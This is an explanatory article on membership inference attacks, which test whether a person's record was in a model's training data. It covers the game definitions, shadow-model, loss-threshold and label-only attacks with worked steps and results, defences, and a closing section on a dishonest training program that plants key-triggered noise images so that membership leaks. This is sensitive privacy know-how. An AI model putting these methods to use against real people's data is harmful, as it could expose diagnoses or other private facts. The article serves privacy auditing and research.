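# Membership inference attacks: testing whether a person's data was used to train a model

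## What the test asks and how it is scored

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. Whoever runs it can query the trained model, called the *target model*, and has a record to test, such as a chest X-ray, a row from a hospital's files, or a paragraph of text. The record is a *member* if it was in the training data and a *non-member* otherwise. An outsider can run the test to learn something about a person. Model owners also run it to check the privacy of their own models, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the usual way to do this.

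Membership reveals whatever criteria a person had to meet to get into the dataset, so how much a correct answer matters depends on who is in the data. If a hospital trained its model on all its patients, membership shows little more than that a person once visited. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives a much worse case: a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an employer who finds that an applicant's blood test was in that data learns the applicant's diagnosis, even if the model never outputs a name or a disease.

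### Where the question came from

Geneticists faced this problem before machine-learning researchers did. To find the genetic variants behind a disease, they compare many people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions where people commonly differ by a single letter. Many studies published their results as summary statistics, giving for each position the share of the group's DNA with one letter rather than the other. Researchers assumed that nobody could identify individuals from these pooled figures.

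Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they do not. Their test needs the DNA profile of the person in question, the pooled frequencies of the group, and the frequencies of a reference population with similar ancestry. At each position a person's own frequency for a letter is 0, 0.5 or 1, since people have two copies. The test takes the distance from the person to the reference population and subtracts the distance from the person to the group:

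D = |person − reference| − |person − group|

Suppose the person is at 0.5, the reference population at 0.30 and the group at 0.31. Then D is 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01, so the person is very slightly closer to the group. A difference at one position means nothing by itself, but a participant's DNA shifts the group's figures slightly toward their own profile at every position. The average of D is therefore above zero for participants and should be near zero for outsiders. Over hundreds of thousands of positions, a standard statistical test can distinguish participants from outsiders.

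Homer and colleagues tested this on lab-made DNA mixtures with known contributors. In mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives, even when a person supplied well under 1% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures, the test also flagged contributors' parents and children. Their paper is mostly about forensic science, and they address the consequence for genome studies near the end of the discussion.

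The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust responded by closing public access to pooled frequencies from the studies they had funded. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) collected reactions ranging from complaints that the public's trust was already gone to complaints that bureaucrats were blocking research over a tiny risk. One contributor, the geneticist Martin Bobrow, pointed out that the attack can do little harm unless the attacker already has the target's DNA profile. Another, the biostatistician Bruce Weir, summarised follow-up work in which the test seldom flagged outsiders as participants but could miss many real participants. Its results also shifted when the reference population was a poor match.

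In 2018, NIH reopened access to the summary results of most studies. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, wrote that the agency knew of no case in which anyone had used such results to match a person to a study, except in research meant to show that it was possible. This is only modest reassurance, because someone who succeeded would have no reason to report it. Still, attackers had material to work with, since journals and other databases had kept publishing such statistics throughout the decade. A December 2025 draft policy (NIH, 2025) named genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need access controls.

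NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on restricted genomic data as a derivative of those data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who have the same approval, and may not keep it when the project closes. Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the restriction as a temporary pause and asked for ways to prevent leaks, giving membership inference as its example.

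### The membership game

To make the question exact, researchers state it as a game between two parties, a device they borrowed from cryptography. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave a version that much later work builds on:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin, out of the adversary's sight.
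3. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population.
4. The challenger hands the adversary this record and access to the model.
5. The adversary answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

An adversary who guesses at random wins half the time. Any success above that should come from information in the model, provided that the members and the fresh records come from the same population. If the members were all older than the fresh records, for example, the adversary could win by looking at dates, without using the model.

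Small changes to the rules can let an adversary beat random guessing without looking at the model. Carlini and colleagues require that the fresh record not be in the training set. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of such games, show how this rule can fail. If half of all draws from a population produce the same record, that record is almost certain to be in the training set, so it can almost never appear as a non-member. An adversary who answers "member" whenever it appears, and "non-member" otherwise, wins about three times in four. Yeom and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing the fresh record to match a training record. The two rules are nearly equivalent in large datasets with few duplicates.

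A bigger choice is what to average over. The game above picks the record at random, so it measures the risk to a typical record. A patient who wants to know their own risk needs a game that fixes their record and repeats the training many times, with and without it. An auditor looking for the worst case may let the adversary choose the record, and a clever adversary will choose an unusual one that the model would be unlikely to get right unless it had trained on it. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) defines separate games for the average case, a fixed model, a fixed record, and a worst-case record and dataset. A reassuring result in the average-case game is weak evidence that the worst-case risk is low.

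### What the adversary has to work with

In the standard game, the attacker has the complete record and its correct label (for an X-ray, the diagnosis that the model was meant to learn). As in Bobrow's point about DNA, the attacker already has the data and is missing only whether it was used in training. Most attacks also assume that the attacker has similar records from the same population. The attacker can use these to train *shadow models*, which stand in for the target model but have known training data, and study how these models behave on records they were and were not trained on.

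Access to the target model varies. With *black-box* access, the adversary can only submit inputs and see outputs. Some services return just a label, such as "spam", while others return scores, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. With *white-box* access, the adversary can inspect everything, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. *Grey-box* access falls in between. For example, the adversary might know the model's architecture or which public model its developers started from. More access can make an attack easier, but Salem and colleagues note that a correct answer does the same harm however the adversary got it.

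Membership inference is easy to confuse with two other attacks. In training-data extraction, the adversary starts without the record and gets the model to reproduce it, for instance a passage of training text. In attribute inference, the adversary has part of a record, such as a medical file without the genetic result, and uses the model to infer the missing part.

### Scoring the answers

Most attacks give each record a score, where a higher score means the record is more likely to be a member. The attacker picks a cut-off. Here are invented results for one attack on 100 members and 100 non-members, at three cut-offs.

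| Cut-off | Members called members | Non-members called members | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1% | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Lenient | 90 | 80 | 90% | 80% | 55% | 0.10 |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly calls members. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. *Balanced accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct when half the records are members. At the middle cut-off, the attack correctly classifies 60 members and 60 non-members out of 200 records, so its balanced accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

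*Advantage* is TPR minus FPR, so guessing gives 0. Yeom and colleagues define it equivalently as twice the probability of winning the game, minus one. Salem and colleagues generalize it to tests in which members are not exactly half of the records. They subtract the accuracy the adversary could reach without the model from the attack's accuracy, then divide by the largest possible improvement over that baseline. For example, if 90% of the records are members, answering "member" every time gives 90% accuracy, so an attack with 95% accuracy has an advantage of 0.05 divided by 0.10, or 0.5.

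Plotting TPR against FPR at every cut-off produces the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), which runs from the corner where the attack labels nobody a member to the corner where it labels everybody one. The area under the curve, the *AUC*, equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. Connecting the table's three points and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.63.

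Which attack is worse for privacy can depend on which of these summaries is used. The middle cut-off has the highest balanced accuracy, but 40 of its 100 accusations are false, compared with 1 of 11 at the strict cut-off. Many recent papers report TPR at a very low FPR because an accusation is weak evidence of membership if the attack accuses outsiders nearly as often as members.

### Loss, the generalisation gap and differential privacy

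Attacks can work because training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss* on members only, so members tend to end up with lower loss than comparable non-members. Loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts a record. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of about 2.3.

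The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Carlini and colleagues, for example, trained an image classifier that was right on 92% of new images, 8 percentage points below its accuracy on the training images. A model with a large gap is *overfitted*.

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee about the training procedure. For any two training sets that differ in one record, any outcome of training is at most e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number that the developer sets. When ε is near zero, the factor is near 1 and one record can hardly change the result. Developers usually get the guarantee by adding random noise during training.

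Under ε-differential privacy, swapping one record in the training set can change the probability that an attack answers "member" by at most a factor of e^ε, because the attack's answer depends on the model. TPR is therefore at most e^ε times FPR, and the advantage, TPR − FPR, is at most (e^ε − 1) times FPR. Since FPR cannot exceed 1, the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, the bound that Yeom and colleagues proved.

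With ε at 0.1, no attack, known or future, can have an advantage above about 0.11. This bound weakens quickly as ε grows, and above about 0.7 it rules out nothing, because no attack can have an advantage greater than 1. The inequality between TPR and FPR remains useful at larger values of ε. With ε at 1, an attack with an FPR of 1% can have a TPR of at most 2.7%.

### Records and people

These definitions concern a single record, but people often contribute several. One patient may have six X-rays in a dataset, and one author may have hundreds of posts. A *person-level test* asks whether any of a person's records were in the training data. Salem and colleagues describe a version in which the adversary has all of the person's records, which makes the task easier than judging one record. In a harder version, the adversary has none of the exact records and knows only what the person's data tend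 to look like.

The difference between a record and a person also matters for protection. If training provides a differential privacy guarantee of ε for each record, a person with twenty records has a weaker guarantee of 20ε, unless the developer set up the guarantee per person.

Knolle and colleagues score each patient by their most exposed record because, they reason, one correct answer about any record is enough to tell whether the patient was in the data. This makes sense as a measure of exposure, but an attacker who accused a person whenever any one record tested positive would also make more false accusations. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of non-member records and its errors are independent, a person with twenty records who was never in the data has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

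## Shadow models against commercial classifiers, 2017

Shokri, Stronati and Shmatikov (2016) presented the first membership inference attack on machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. Congzheng Song co-authored the 2017 revision, which added hospital data and changed several results. Two cloud services, Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, built many of the models they attacked. A customer uploaded labelled records, and the service trained a classifier that the customer could let others query. Google's customers could not change any settings, and neither company told customers what kind of model it used.

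The attack is black-box and works from the target's *prediction vector*, a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1.

### One shopper's record, step by step

The main experiments used shopping histories from a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Each of the 197,324 records has 600 yes/no entries, one per product, showing whether the shopper bought it. The data came with no classes to predict, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the shoppers into up to 100 "purchase styles". They then trained the target model on 10,000 of these records to predict a shopper's style.

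Suppose an attacker has the record of a shopper with style number 37 and wants to know whether it was among the 10,000 training records. The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. The attacker gathers records of other shoppers and trains 20 shadow models on the same cloud service. Each shadow model gets 10,000 training records, and the attacker sets aside another 10,000 that it never sees. The shadow models' datasets may overlap with each other but not with the target's.
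2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with the records set aside for it. The attacker labels the prediction vectors "in" for the first group and "out" for the second. Twenty shadow models yield 400,000 labelled vectors.
3. The attacker sorts the vectors by the shopper's true style and trains a separate attack classifier for each style. In the data for style 37, the "in" vectors might typically put 97% on style 37, while the "out" vectors put 70% there and scatter the rest over similar styles. The attack classifier learns to tell these two patterns apart.
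4. The attacker submits the shopper's record to the target model, which returns a vector with 96% on style 37. The attack classifier for style 37 takes this vector and gives a 0.9 probability that it is an "in" vector. The attacker answers "member".

The method relies on the target and the shadow models behaving alike. Shokri and colleagues argue that they will if the same service trains them on similar data, even when the attacker doesn't know how the service works. The attack uses one classifier per class because a model's usual output differs between classes. A probability of 96% might be ordinary for a common, easily recognised style but suggest that the record was in the training data for a rare one.

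Within a class, though, the attack treats all records alike. If a shopper's habits are very typical of style 37, a model trained without their record might still assign them to that style with 96% confidence, and the attack would wrongly flag them. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the attack on two image datasets and allowed it to flag only 0.1% of non-members, it found 0.3% of the members in one and 1.6% in the other.

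The attacker also pays the service for each shadow model. *ML-Leaks* (2018) cut the number needed to one, and other attacks use none.

### Three ways to get shadow data

The attacker in this example had real records from the same population. Shokri and colleagues also tried three kinds of substitute data that an attacker without such records could use.

The first uses the target model to generate records. The attacker picks a class and starts with random values for all 600 entries. At each step, the attacker changes some randomly chosen entries, queries the target, and keeps the change if the target's probability for the chosen class has not fallen. The attacker initially changes 128 entries at a time, then halves that number after about ten rejected changes in a row, down to a minimum of four. Once the chosen class is the target's top prediction with a probability above 20%, the attacker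 accepts the record with a chance equal to that probability, and otherwise keeps searching.

Making each record this way took 156 queries on average, so the researchers' 30,000 records needed about 4.7 million. A service could notice that many queries or charge for them. The method also depends on finding convincing inputs by trial and error, which is feasible for 600 yes/no entries but would be much harder for large photographs.

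The second substitute uses population statistics. If 12% of shoppers buy a certain product, the attacker sets that entry to "yes" in 12% of the invented records, and fills in every other entry the same way, each independently. The invented shoppers buy each product at the right rate, but links between products are lost, so one who buys nappies is no more likely to buy baby food. The researchers made 187,300 such records and trained 20 shadow models on them.

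They tested both substitutes against the Google model with 100 purchase styles. As in all their experiments, half of the tested records were members. They report *precision*, the share of records flagged as members that are members, and recall, another name for TPR. Because half the records are members, these two figures determine the FPR and the balanced accuracy, which the table also includes.

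| Shadow data | Precision | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% | 7% | 96% |
| Population statistics | 79.5% | 99.1% | 26% | 87% |
| Queries to the target | 89.6% | 52.6% | 6% | 73% |

In their introduction, Shokri and colleagues report 90% accuracy for the attack with fully synthetic data, but that figure is the precision in the last row. The attack missed nearly half of the members, and its balanced accuracy was well below that of the attack built on simple statistics. It did worst on rare styles, and its precision was below 10% for a few styles that each made up less than 0.6% of the training data. Some of these had fewer than 30 training records, and the search could not find realistic examples of them.

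The third substitute is real data with errors, which an attacker might get from a slightly different population. The researchers tested it on a dataset of places that people in Bangkok had visited, replacing a share of the entries in the shadow data with random values. Precision was 67.8% with clean data, 66.6% with 10% of entries replaced and 61.3% with 20% replaced. The attack found at least 98% of members each time, but it also wrongly flagged about 47% of non-members with clean data and 63% with 20% of entries replaced.

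### Results by dataset

These are the results against models that Google's service trained. The attacker had real shadow data.

| Dataset | Classes | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Bangkok locations | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
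| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Purchases | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Purchases | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

Guessing would give a precision of 50%, so the attack failed on the census records and nearly failed on the digits. The census model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Most of the models were trained on 10,000 records. The location model, which sorted people into 30 types by where they went, was trained on far fewer (the paper gives both 1,200 and 1,600).

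The researchers attacked models from both Google and Amazon trained on purchases with 100 styles. The attack's median precision across the styles was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's with default settings. It found almost all members in both cases.

The hospital data came from the Texas health department's records of patients' stays. The model had to predict which of the 100 most common procedures a patient had undergone. The researchers used 10 shadow models for this dataset. They attacked both the Google model in the table and a neural network they had trained on their own computers. The attack did better on their own network, with a balanced accuracy of 83%, a precision of 77% and a TPR of 95%.

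Shokri and colleagues stress this result most, because people have good reason to keep a hospital stay private. However, an attacker who can run this test already has the patient's discharge record, and so knows about the stay and the diagnosis. The attacker would learn more from membership only if the training set were narrower, for example limited to patients in a particular drug trial.

For images, the researchers used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small colour pictures with 10 and 100 classes of object. They trained the target networks themselves, which let them vary the amount of training data. Each attack used 100 shadow models. On CIFAR-10, the median precision across classes fell from 78% with 2,500 training images to 71% with 15,000. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 100% with 4,600 images to 97% with 29,540. The attack again found almost all members.

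The attack's strong CIFAR-100 results came against a very poor model. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) lists the model's accuracy on new images as 20%, compared with about 96% for the best models now. The model classified nearly all of its training images correctly but got four in five others wrong, which made members very easy to spot.

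### Number of classes and overfitting

In the purchase experiments, the attack's precision rose steadily with the number of classes. Shokri and colleagues offer two reasons. A model with more classes returns a longer prediction vector, which gives the attacker more information. With two classes, the vector is effectively a single number, since the two probabilities must add up to 1. A model with more classes also has to learn finer details of its training records to tell the classes apart.

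This experiment cannot separate these reasons from other causes. The training set stayed at 10,000 records, so going from 2 styles to 100 cut the average number of records per style from 5,000 to 100. The generalisation gap also grew, from under 2 percentage points to 34. When the researchers compared classes within a model, they found higher precision for classes with fewer records and for classes with larger gaps.

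The gap does not fully explain the differences in precision, though. It grew from 22 points to 31 between 20 and 50 styles, which is less than it grew between 2 and 10 styles. Yet precision rose from 59% to 86% between 20 and 50 styles, after rising by less than 5 points between 2 and 10.

On the same 100-style task, Google's model leaked more than Amazon's default model, although its gap between training and test accuracy was smaller (34 points against 47). Raising the maximum number of training passes on Amazon's service from 10 to 100 widened the gap to about 50 points and improved the attack, but the attack still worked better on Google's model. Shokri and colleagues conclude that overfitting makes a model of a given type leak more, and that the type of model also matters. They could not identify what made Google's models more vulnerable, because Google did not disclose how it built them.

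To see what the attack was picking up, they compared the target's outputs on members and non-members. One of their measures was how uncertain each prediction was, using normalised entropy:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the n classes. The result is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly. The target model was noticeably more accurate and less uncertain on members than on non-members of the same class where the attack worked well, but there was little difference between the two groups where it failed.

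### Defences

The researchers tried four defences on neural networks that they had trained themselves:

- **Shorter output.** The model returns only its top few classes, or just the name of the top class with no probability.
- **Rounding.** The model returns probabilities with fewer decimal places.
- **Higher temperature.** The model divides its raw class scores by a number *t* before turning them into probabilities, which makes every prediction look less certain.
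- **Regularisation.** During training, the developer adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller and makes it harder for the model to fit individual records.

The table shows how the networks and the attack fared. Both tasks had 100 classes.

| Defence | Purchases: model's accuracy on new data | Purchases: attack's balanced accuracy | Hospital: model's accuracy on new data | Hospital: attack's balanced accuracy |
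|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Top three classes only | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Name of top class only | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| One decimal place | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Temperature 20 | 66% | 84% | 55% | 76% |
| Regularisation, λ = 0.001 | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| Strongest regularisation tried | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Rounding and returning only the top three classes hardly affected the attack, but Shokri and colleagues are too generous in calling it robust against the other defences. Returning only the name of the top class cut its advantage on purchases from 0.84 to 0.32. The remaining advantage may have little to do with the shadow models. If the networks classified nearly all of their training records correctly, an attacker could reach about 67% accuracy on purchases and 72% on hospital stays by calling a record a member whenever the model classified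 it correctly.

Moderate regularisation raised the purchase model's accuracy from 66% to 72% and reduced the attack's advantage from 0.84 to 0.54. On the hospital data, however, the regularisation penalty that reduced the attack to near guessing also lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The researchers did not test differential privacy, which they noted can make a model much less accurate when ε is small.

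### More outsiders and better models

Every precision figure so far comes from a test in which half the records were members. Outside an experiment, an attacker may be checking many people of whom only a few were in the data. If p is the share of members among the people tested, then:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The attack on Google's purchase model correctly identified 99.4% of members and wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members. If half the records tested are members, 93.5% of those it flags are members. For the same model and attack, this precision falls to about 62% if 10% of the records are members, and to about 13% if 1% are, which means about seven of every eight flagged records would be non-members.

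Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured how the attack's precision changes when non-members outnumber members. Their example is a model trained on patients admitted to hospital in an epidemic, where the non-members are everyone else in the city. They re-ran the shadow-model attack on an enlarged version of the purchase data, with the cut-off chosen to maximise precision. Precision was 73% with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 33% with ten non-members for each member. Precision fell less on the Texas hospital data, from 89% to 84% when the number of non-members doubled. With the strict cut-off used there, the attack found only about 15% of the members.

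Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when 10% of the tested records are members. The shadow-model attack fails this test on every dataset they list for it. Its highest precision, the 97% on CIFAR-100, drops to 78%.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker already knows. An employer that tested a whole city would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. One that knows an applicant was treated at the right hospital in the right year starts with much better odds, perhaps better than even. 78% is far from proof, but it could be enough for an employer to quietly reject someone. Jebreel and colleagues accept that uncertain results can give an attacker leads, though they think the remaining doubt still protects people.

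The other open question is how much the results depend on poor models. Carlini and colleagues note that early studies often attacked models with error rates two to five times those of the models in their own study. Shokri and colleagues did not cause the overfitting in Google's models, however. A customer who uploaded 10,000 shopping records would have got the same kind of model, with no warning and no way to adjust it. The leak was real for those customers, but a well-trained model might not leak as much.

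In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues trained models on half of the purchase dataset, about ten times as many records as in 2017. These models reached 95% accuracy on new shoppers, compared with 66% for Google's. A stronger attack, with 256 shadow models, found 4.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Further measures against overfitting reduced this to 0.8% and lowered the model's accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The attack still found eight times as many members as guessing would at the same FPR.

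Carlini and colleagues consider the purchase and hospital datasets too simple to support general conclusions about privacy, and have urged researchers to stop using them. Researchers still use them, for instance in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025). The shadow-model attack is also still in use. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) includes it among the tests that AI agents run on clinical models, because an agent can run it from a command line without access to the model's internals. The attack may understate how much a model leaks, according to the paper.

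## Loss and confidence thresholds, and the link to overfitting

Shokri and colleagues observed that overfitted models tend to leak more, but their attack used a trained classifier, which made it hard to say exactly why. Yeom and colleagues replaced the classifier with a rule simple enough to analyse mathematically. The attacker submits a record, uses the correct label to calculate the model's loss on it, and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a cut-off. In the simplest version, the cut-off is the model's average loss on its training data, which developers often publish.

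Suppose the average training loss is 0.05, which is the loss when a model gives the correct label a probability of 95%. If the model gives the correct diagnosis for an X-ray a probability of 97%, the loss is 0.03, which is below the average, so the attacker answers "member". At 80%, the loss is 0.22, which is above the average, so the attacker answers "non-member". The attack needs only one query and no shadow models.

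A cruder rule needs only the predicted label. It flags a record as a member if the model classifies it correctly. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *gap attack*. If a model correctly classifies 100% of its training records and 92% of new ones, the rule flags every member, for a TPR of 100%, but also flags 92% of non-members. Its balanced accuracy is (100% + 8%) / 2 = 54%, and its advantage is 1.00 − 0.92 = 0.08.

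For this model, the rule is much better at excluding people than at identifying them. A misclassified record cannot have been in the training data, but a correct classification raises a 50% probability of membership to only about 52%.

### The gap as a minimum level of leakage

In the example, the advantage equals the generalisation gap. Yeom and colleagues proved a general version for any loss that always lies between 0 and some maximum B. Their attack looks at the record's loss and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, and "member" otherwise. It follows that:

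TPR = 1 − (average loss on members) / B

FPR = 1 − (average loss on non-members) / B

advantage = TPR − FPR = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B

The last numerator is the generalisation gap, so the advantage is the gap divided by B. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, then B is 1 and the attack becomes the gap attack, whose advantage is the difference between training and test accuracy.

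The theorem describes one simple attack, and the best possible attack does at least as well. A large gap therefore guarantees a leak, but a leak is still possible when the gap is small. The theorem also does not directly cover the logarithmic loss that most classifiers train on, because that loss has no maximum.

For models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, Yeom and colleagues assumed that errors follow a normal distribution, with a wider spread on new records than on training records. If the spread is twice as wide, the best cut-off is 1.36 times the training spread. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors smaller than that, which gives the attacker an advantage of 0.32. An attacker who knows only the training spread can use it as the cut-off and get an advantage of 0.30.

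They tested this on rat gene data, warfarin doses for 4,819 patients, and 2,416 Netflix users' ratings of a *Dragon Ball Z* title. The results matched the theory when the attacker knew both spreads. When the attacker knew only the training spread, the attack did much better than predicted, because the training errors clustered more tightly around zero than they would in a normal distribution.

They also tested the loss threshold on image classifiers and compared the results with those published for the shadow-model attack. Both attacks found more than 99% of members. The false positive rates below were calculated from the precision figures, using the fact that half the tested images were members.

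| Images | Loss threshold: precision | Loss threshold: FPR | Shadow models: precision | Shadow models: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50.5% | 98% | 51.7% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 44% | 72–74% | 35–39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 14% | over 99% | about 1% or less |

Yeom and colleagues describe the precision of their simple rule as only slightly lower than that of the attack they compared it with. That is fair for the first two datasets, but on CIFAR-100 their rule wrongly flagged at least fourteen times as many non-members.

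### Three steps towards an attacker who knows less

*ML-Leaks* started from the shadow-model attack and removed its requirements in three steps.

The researchers first used one shadow model instead of ten, and a single attack classifier instead of one per class. This classifier receives only the target model's three highest probabilities, in descending order. The simpler attack worked almost as well. The attacker did not need to copy the target's design closely either. When the target's type was unknown, the researchers trained three common types of model on the same data and pooled their outputs, which worked nearly as well except against random forests.

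In the second step, the attacker has no data from the target's population and trains the shadow model on unrelated data. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts worked almost as well against a CIFAR-100 image classifier as one trained on images. This works because the attack classifier uses only how sharply the top three probabilities fall off, not the records or the class names.

| What the attacker gave up | Target model | Precision / TPR before | Precision / TPR after |
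|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten shadow models | CIFAR-100 | 95% / 94% | 95% / 95% |
| Knowledge of the target's settings (shadow settings halved) | Purchases | 89% / 86% | 86% / 83% |
| Knowledge of the target's type | Random forest, purchases | 100% / 100% | 94% / 93% |
| Similar data (newsgroup posts instead) | CIFAR-100 | 95% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Similar data (Bangkok locations instead) | Google's purchase model | 90% / 89% | 80% / 78% |

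In the last row, the share of false accusations doubled from one in ten to one in five. Some other pairs of datasets did not work at all, and an attacker with no data from the target's population would have trouble finding out in advance which pairs work.

The third step removed the shadow model. The attacker answers "member" if the target model's highest probability is above a cut-off. Unlike the loss threshold, this doesn't require the correct label. The researchers submitted 1,000 random inputs, such as images of pure noise, as stand-ins for non-members, and set the cut-off at the level that the top 10% exceeded. The highest probability separated members from non-members with an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets. This attack did slightly worse than the other two, mostly in precision, and it did poorly on purchases with 10 styles.

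These figures have the same weakness as the 2017 results, because the target models were badly overfitted. The CIFAR-100 model's accuracy was only 22% on new images, 78 percentage points lower than on its training images. When the researchers trained it with *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, the first attack's precision fell from 95% to 61%, while the model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

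### Attacks that see only the label

One defence against attacks that use a model's probabilities is to hide or distort them. MemGuard, for example, adds noise to the probabilities but leaves the top class unchanged. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can get around such defences by submitting altered copies of a record and checking whether the label changes.

For an image, the attacker looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The size of that change measures the image's distance from the model's *decision boundary*, where its answer switches from one class to another. In the simplest classifiers, this distance carries the same information as the probability. Neural networks behave similarly enough for the method to work, and members tend to lie further from the boundary. For a row of yes/no entries, the attacker flips entries at random and counts how often the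 label stays the same.

The table gives balanced accuracy. The last column uses the distance to the boundary for CIFAR-100 and random changes for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Attack on probabilities | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Purchases, 100 styles | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Bangkok locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
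| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the attack on probabilities to 50% on the last four datasets but had no effect on the label-only attack. The results also show that returning only the name of the top class, one of the better defences from 2017, is weaker than it seemed. It had held Shokri and colleagues' attack on purchases to 66%, about what the gap attack achieves, but an attacker who queries the model repeatedly can get back to 87%.

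These attacks need many queries. The boundary attack uses about 2,500 per image, which costs roughly $0.25 at the rates the researchers quote, and the attack based on random changes uses 10,000 per record. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports a similar boundary attack and also finds that distorting the probabilities does not defend against it. *OSLO* (2024) reports that such attacks tend to find few members at a low FPR.

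Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models that return only text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes one such attack, PETAL, which uses similarity in meaning as a substitute for the hidden probability of each word or word fragment.

### Leaks without a large gap

Yeom and colleagues also showed that a model can leak membership almost perfectly with hardly any gap. Their construction needs a dishonest training program, for instance in a cloud service or a software library, and an attacker who shares its secret keys. With three keys, it works as follows:

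1. For each training image, the program uses the keys to generate three noise-like images and an arbitrary label for each.
2. It adds these to the training data and trains the model as usual, so the model memorises the arbitrary labels.
3. To test an image, the attacker generates its three noise images with the same keys and submits them to the model.
4. The attacker answers "member" if the model returns all three of the expected labels.

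With ten classes, a non-member has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck. In experiments with sufficiently large networks, the attack's advantage was at least 0.9 on digits and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100. The extra training lowered the models' accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. The attack worked about equally well on digits and CIFAR-100, although the gap was under 2 points for digits and at least 80 for CIFAR-100. Measuring the gap would not reveal this leak, because developers measure it on ordinary images and the leak appears only on noise images.

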